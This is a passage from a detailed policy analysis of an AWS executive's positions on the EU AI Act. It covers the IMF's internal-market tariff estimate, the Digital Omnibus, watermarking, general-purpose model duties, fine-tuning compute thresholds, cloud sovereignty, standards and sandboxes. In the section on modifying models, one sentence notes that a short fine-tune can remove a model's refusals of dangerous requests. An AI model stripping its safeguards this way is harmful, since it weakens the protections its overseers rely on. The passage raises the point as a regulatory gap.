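In the July 2026 article, Rubel wrote that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that fragmentation in Europe's internal market imposes "the equivalent of a 110% tariff on innovation". The IMF's figure is for trade in services. Kammer (2024), in *Scaling Up the Single Market to Boost Productivity*, equated the cost of selling services between EU countries to a tariff of about 110%, and the cost of selling goods to one of about 45%, compared with 15% for goods between US states. The IMF's *Opening Remarks at the Press Conference on the Economic Outlook for Europe* (2025) repeated the 110% figure for services. Superintelligence's summary of the 2026 Strand Partners report also refers to services, so the word "innovation" may be Rubel's own.

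The Act cannot account for any of the 110%. The estimate uses 2020 data, according to the IMF passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Europe's Internal Trade Barriers* (2025), and the Commission did not propose the Act until April 2021.

This tariff is an estimate that economists infer from missing trade, not a charge that any business pays. They use a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries should trade from factors such as the size of their economies, the distance between them and whether they share a language. They then compare trade across borders with trade inside each country and calculate what tariff would explain the shortfall. The result depends heavily on how strongly they assume trade responds to price. Suppose a border cuts trade to a hundredth of the predicted level. A tariff of 80% would explain the loss if each 1% rise in cost reduces trade by about 7.8%, but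 it would take a tariff of about 150% if each 1% rise reduces trade by only 5%.

The European Central Bank published its own estimates in *What is the untapped potential of the EU Single Market?* (Bernasconi, Cordemans and colleagues, 2025). The researchers estimated about 95% for services but warned against comparing such numbers with real tariffs, and called them an upper bound on the barriers that governments could remove. The model counts anything that keeps trade at home, including national tastes and people's reluctance to travel abroad for a haircut. The cross-border trade figures also exclude companies' sales to foreign customers through local subsidiaries. For goods, earlier estimates range from 8% to 60%, and the economist Bini Smaghi (2025) argued in *Europe's Internal Tariffs* that the IMF's 44% lacks solid foundations.

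To estimate what policy could achieve, Bernasconi and colleagues asked what would happen if every EU country traded as freely as the Netherlands, the most open in their data. The cost for services would fall by about 9 percentage points, and people in the EU would be about 1.8% better off in the long run. This large gain supports Rubel's general complaint about fragmentation, but the fall in cost is much smaller than removing a 110% tariff would produce. Information and communication, the sector closest to AWS's business, was also among those where barriers had fallen fastest since 2005.

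### Rubel's demands and the Digital Omnibus

In April 2026 Rubel asked for harmonised enforcement, less overlap between laws and an end to size-based thresholds. The Digital Omnibus became law that July. Rubel does not appear to have publicly commented on it by name. The July 2026 article does not mention it either, though it calls for governments to reduce fragmentation so that businesses can "scale across borders without friction".

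The Omnibus on AI is one of two proposals that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. The other concerns data, privacy and cybersecurity law, according to the European Parliament's *A Digital Omnibus*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the whole package should save businesses €5 billion by 2029. Spread evenly over the EU's 26 million businesses, that is about €190 each, a very small saving for any firm that does spend €42,000 a year on compliance.

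Rubel got part of what AWS wants on enforcement. The Omnibus gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had proposed that the Office alone supervise AI systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model inside them. Under that design, Amazon would answer to one authority for an assistant built on its own Nova model. A small firm that builds recruitment software on another company's model would still deal with national authorities, so the change helps large developers most. The change also does little for the 41% of businesses that named fragmentation within the EU as a challenge when they expand, because much of that fragmentation comes from national laws that the Omnibus does not change.

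The Omnibus did less to reduce overlap. Orrick notes that it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which eases one conflict between the Act and the GDPR. But the two laws still apply side by side.

The Omnibus keeps the size thresholds but extends certain exemptions to small mid-caps, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized firm as having fewer than 250 employees and a small mid-cap as having fewer than 750, with financial limits in both cases. A firm that grows from 240 to 260 people can now keep some of its relief, but it still faces losing it as it approaches 750. Amazon asked the EU in its announcement to reform size-based rules so that companies "are not penalised for crossing a growth milestone", but the Omnibus only postpones that penalty. Kammer instead recommended making tax and regulatory incentives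 for small firms temporary. If relief ended after a set number of years, a firm would gain nothing by staying small.

### The dispute over the Omnibus

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that businesses complained the EU's wider effort to cut regulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The effect on job applicants illustrates the rights argument. Data-protection and equality law protect them during the delay, but providers of software that ranks candidates do not have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, logs and human oversight until December 2027.

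Other critics doubted that the Omnibus simplified much. The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society organisation, wrote that the changes might have complicated things further. The legal scholar Raposo, who like Rubel thinks the Act regulates too much, called them "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). ACT, which represents small technology companies, was more positive. It had argued that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for its members, and in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) it welcomed the Omnibus for addressing several of their concerns but listed remaining gaps.

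The EU institutions deny that they weakened the law. In its press release on the June 2026 vote, the European Parliament described the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Supporters of delay argued that companies could not sensibly prepare while the technical standards were unfinished. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) largely accepted this, added that national authorities still had to hire and train staff, and called the changes "calibration, not capitulation". Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considered the member states' delays an even bigger factor.

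This defence convincingly justifies the delay, and it fits Rubel's demand for clarity, since a deadline without standards would have left firms guessing. It does not explain why the EU put the delay into a larger and more contested law. Caroli pointed out that the Commission could have changed the dates alone in perhaps a couple of months. Instead, the Omnibus entered into force only six days before the old deadline. Until shortly before then, a careful firm had to prepare for requirements that might not apply. Brown and Katanich had already reported in 2024 that companies hesitate over AI when they have no assurance that the rules won't change dramatically.

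## Generative models, cloud providers, standards and sandboxes

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements but kept the duties on generative AI close to their original schedule. Rubel supported one of these duties, the marking of AI-made content, well before it became binding. Reporting on the Irish hearing in May 2024, RTÉ said the industry was only looking at "possibly introducing" a watermark. By May 2026 Rubel sounded more enthusiastic, telling Deslandes that the most exciting prospect was using AI to counter its own risks, for example by "watermarking AI-generated content to combat misinformation".

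### Watermarking

A watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect. In an image, it can be a faint pattern spread across the pixels. In text, the model slightly favours certain words over equally good alternatives, and a detector checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. A label in a file's metadata is simpler, but a screenshot removes it.

AWS's corporate position is that "audio provenance doesn't require new technology," as it wrote on its blog for media companies, where it described a system built around AudioSeal, an open-source watermark. Amazon's image generators also add invisible watermarks.

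Article 50 of the Act requires a machine-readable mark that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The European Commission explains that businesses must also disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, though the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Generative systems already on the market when these duties began on 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, two months less than the original proposal allowed, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

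A voluntary code of practice on how to comply calls for providers to combine an invisible watermark with digitally signed metadata and to offer a public detection tool. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers. The European Commission's (2026) list of them includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon.

Amazon can legally decline to sign, and it may sign later. But a provider that hasn't signed must show that its own method is adequate, and each country's authorities will judge that separately. Rubel objects to this kind of fragmented enforcement. Amazon will avoid much of it, because the AI Office alone will supervise most systems that Amazon builds on its own models.

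Amazon's customers are more exposed because the marking duty falls on the provider of the finished system. For example, a start-up that builds an advertising tool on an Amazon image model has to make sure the pictures carry a mark. It will probably rely on the watermark already in the model. Model developers can sign the code to support such customers.

It is unclear how well watermarks combat misinformation. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in 2026 and acknowledged two limits, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated may carry the mark, while heavily rewritten or very short passages may escape detection. Before the duty applied, only a minority of 50 image generators had adequate watermarking, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*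 (2025).

Even a perfect watermark shows only where content came from, not whether it is accurate. It would appear on an accurate chart drawn by AI but not on a real photograph with a false caption. Someone running an open model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off. Watermarking should therefore help most against casual deepfakes made with mainstream tools, and much less against organised disinformation.

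### Duties on general-purpose models

Rubel does not appear to have commented publicly on the Act's duties for general-purpose models or on the accompanying code of practice. Amazon's position is clearer. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon as a full signatory of the code, whereas xAI signed only its safety and security chapter.

The code follows the duties in the Act. Its transparency chapter contains a form for the technical file that Article 53 requires. The file includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, and the computing and energy used to train it, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Firms that build on the model receive separate information about what it can and can't do. The copyright chapter covers respecting the opt-outs of rights holders who don't want their work analysed. The safety chapter applies only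 to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

Signing gives Amazon a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but does not prove that it complies. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The later deadline applies to Amazon's first Nova models, released in December 2024.

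### When a cloud customer becomes a model provider

Many AWS customers fine-tune a general-purpose model on their own data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of this is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

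If a model took 3×10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴. A customer who fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations reaches 1% of that threshold and does not become its provider.

By a standard formula, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5×10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3×10²⁴ operations, as in the example. Fine-tuning the whole model with 10²² operations would process about 33 billion tokens, far more text than most companies own. The customer would need 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that few current modifications are likely to reach it.

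Developers rarely publish how much computing they used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a customer who can't find out or estimate the figure may use a fixed threshold. The threshold is about 3.3×10²², a third of the amount at which the guidelines presume a model to be general-purpose. For a model with systemic risk, it is about 3.3×10²⁴. Without a figure for the original model, the customer in the example would be at 30% of the lower threshold for becoming a provider, instead of 1%.

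AWS's corporate guidance on fine-tuning is useful but not fully reliable, with three errors that make fine-tuning look riskier than it is. According to the guide that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, the AWS toolkit warns customers at 30% of the computing used to train the original model instead of a third, which errs on the safe side. The guide also says that fine-tuning a model of 3.2 billion parameters on a million tokens takes about 1.9×10¹⁹ operations, but its own formula gives about 1.9×10¹⁶, a thousand times less. Finally, it says that customers who cross the threshold take on the "full obligations" of a model provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the Commission's guidelines limit those obligations to the modification. Such a customer would mainly add details of the new data and training to the original documentation.

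The third can work for fine-tuning but may also miss important modifications that change a model's behaviour using little computing power, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. For example, a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests.

The guidelines also do not settle who must update the documentation when a customer's changes stay below the threshold. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), they imply that the original developer remains responsible, even though it did not make the change and may not know about it. This gap matters because new training data can introduce biases, and it fits Rubel's general complaint about unclear duties better than the threshold does.

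Staying below the threshold affects only the customer's duties for the model. A firm that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells it as recruitment software is still the provider of a high-risk system.

### The cloud and small firms

Rubel told Brown and Katanich in July 2024 that the cloud plays a very important role in narrowing the gap in AI adoption between large firms (about 51%) and smaller ones (about 31%). The quotation that follows in the article is about the cloud's smaller carbon footprint, not how the cloud would narrow the gap. The usual argument is that a ten-person firm can rent powerful computers by the hour when it couldn't afford to buy them.

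That argument is sound but incomplete. AWS had been selling cloud services for 18 years by 2024 and the gap was still 20 percentage points, so access to computing can't be the only obstacle. The firm also needs someone who knows how to use it, and Rubel named missing skills as a barrier in the same interview.

In December 2025 Rubel told Linehan about a different divide, in which start-ups were moving quickly on AI and larger organisations slowly. Both descriptions can be true, because start-ups are a small and unusual part of all small businesses. The cloud may well have helped start-ups without doing much for the average shop or workshop.

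### Who is responsible for compliance in the cloud

AWS's corporate position is that compliance with the Act is a "shared journey". In its 2025 guide, AWS says it provides the "building blocks", while customers remain responsible for working out how the Act applies to them and making sure what they build complies.

This mostly matches the law, although "shared" may reassure customers too much. If a bank's credit-scoring product built on Amazon Bedrock turns out to discriminate, the bank, as the provider, cannot shift its duties to AWS by showing that it used AWS's tools. Bedrock Guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, can block abusive text but can't show whether the bank's scores are fair. AWS's AI Service Cards, which describe the intended uses and limitations of Amazon's services, would be more useful for the bank's technical file.

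Most AI systems face no specific requirements under the Act, but the same guide says the Act requires "all AI systems to meet certain requirements" for fairness, transparency and accountability. A shop owner who believed the guide might prepare for duties the Act doesn't impose.

### Sovereignty and dependence on American firms

Digital sovereignty is a loose term for control over one's own data and technology. Rubel told Linehan that customers want to decide where their data is stored, who can access it and how, and that sovereignty "for us" means giving them that control while letting them grow. There appears to be no public account of Rubel's remarks on a 2026 Berlin panel about cloud and sovereignty.

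AWS as a company takes the same position. Its *Exploring the benefits of artificial intelligence while maintaining digital sovereignty* says leaders have to balance the benefits of AI with security, compliance and resilience. AWS's main product for this is the European Sovereign Cloud, which it runs separately from its other services through companies set up in Germany. When Linehan wrote about the cloud in December 2025, AWS had published its framework of controls, and independent validation was due in 2026.

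Unlike Rubel's definition of sovereignty, Linehan's includes which country's laws apply to the data. Many critics of American cloud companies worry about this. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that the company could not guarantee that data would never be handed over to American authorities in this way, though he said it never had been. Because Amazon owns the European Sovereign Cloud, a German subsidiary and a German data centre may make an American order harder to enforce but do not rule one out.

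Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys. This helps less with AI, because a model normally has to process the decrypted text to answer questions about it.

Customers may also lose access to a service, even if they have full control over their data. For example, sanctions or a trade dispute might force a hospital's American supplier to suspend the service. Concern about market power also prompted the Commission's investigations into whether AWS and Azure are gatekeepers. Rubel's definition covers control over data but not these kinds of dependence.

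The AI Act does not require anyone to store data in Europe or to choose a European supplier. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to make it easier for customers to switch supplier and to guard against foreign governments' access to non-personal data where that would conflict with EU law. Switching is still a large project for a firm that has built its products around one company's tools.

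### Standards and certificates

Rubel appears to have made no public statement on harmonised standards, or on aligning AI rules through the OECD, the G7 or the G20. Such alignment has had some effect, since the Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. But the OECD's AI principles and the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI are voluntary, and following them does not satisfy the Act.

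AWS cites its accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. It was the first major cloud provider to announce this certification, which covers Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. To earn it, an organisation must show an auditor that it has AI policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work.

This certificate doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard can. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then decides whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, a high-risk system built to it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Without such a standard, the provider has to argue from the Act's general wording that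 its system complies.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act's high-risk requirements mostly concern a particular product and the people it might harm, so a well-managed company can still make a biased recruitment tool. The European standards bodies therefore drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires. AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only AWS's services. A bank that builds on Bedrock does not inherit it, although it may help show that the bank chose its supplier with care.

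The difference can affect who checks a product. For example, a provider of a remote biometric identification system may assess its own compliance if it has fully applied harmonised standards, but otherwise it must hire an outside body to do it.

The standards are badly late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but prEN 18286 didn't reach public consultation until that October. In the preamble to the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), EU legislators wrote that delays to standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This strongly supports Rubel's general complaint about uncertainty, because it comes from the institutions that made the law.

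The preamble also calls for standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of product law, such as the rules on medical devices. These could help the founder of a diagnostic AI company, whose overlapping duties Rubel described in October 2026. But they have to build on the harmonised standards for the Act itself, so they will probably come even later.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Rubel does not seem to have spoken publicly about regulatory sandboxes, and AWS's guide to the Act does not mention them. Ireland's AI Advisory Council, on which Rubel sits, has recommended one. Presenting the recommendation, Deirdre Ahern argued that a well-resourced AI Office and a dedicated sandbox were important for Ireland's competitiveness. According to Trinity College Dublin, a sandbox would let businesses, especially start-ups, test a product under supervision, get advice on complying with the Act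 and reduce risks such as algorithmic bias before selling the product.

A firm that enters a sandbox first agrees on a plan with the authority, then develops and tests its system for a limited time with the authority's guidance. At the end it receives a report of what it did and learned, which it can use in its conformity assessment. The authority will not fine the firm for breaches of the Act during the project if the firm follows the plan and guidance in good faith.

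In a sandbox, the small firm with software that ranks job applicants could resolve several questions that general guidance leaves open. It could ask whether a new feature counts as profiling and test its rankings for bias. Because the firm handles personal data, the data-protection authority would also take part, so the firm could discuss the Act and the GDPR in the same project. That is close to the clear point of contact Rubel has asked for.

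But the protection is limited. The report does not give a presumption of compliance, and the firm remains liable if its tests harm someone, so an applicant who loses a job because of a faulty trial can seek compensation. Places are also scarce. Spain's pilot, one of the first, admitted 12 projects in 2025. An authority can learn a lot about those 12 products, but other firms benefit only if it publishes what it learned.

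The Omnibus moved the deadline for each country to have a sandbox from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, as the law firm COBALT reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. This leaves four months before the high-risk requirements apply to recruitment software. The new timetable is an improvement, since both dates fell on the same day under the old one. But four months is short for a firm that has to apply, agree a plan, run tests and fix what it finds. Firms in countries that open their sandboxes early will have an advantage.

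The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox for the systems it supervises, so Amazon could apply with an assistant built on Nova. Small and mid-sized firms have priority, but few of them make general-purpose models, and a firm whose recruitment software runs on another company's model would have to apply to a national sandbox.
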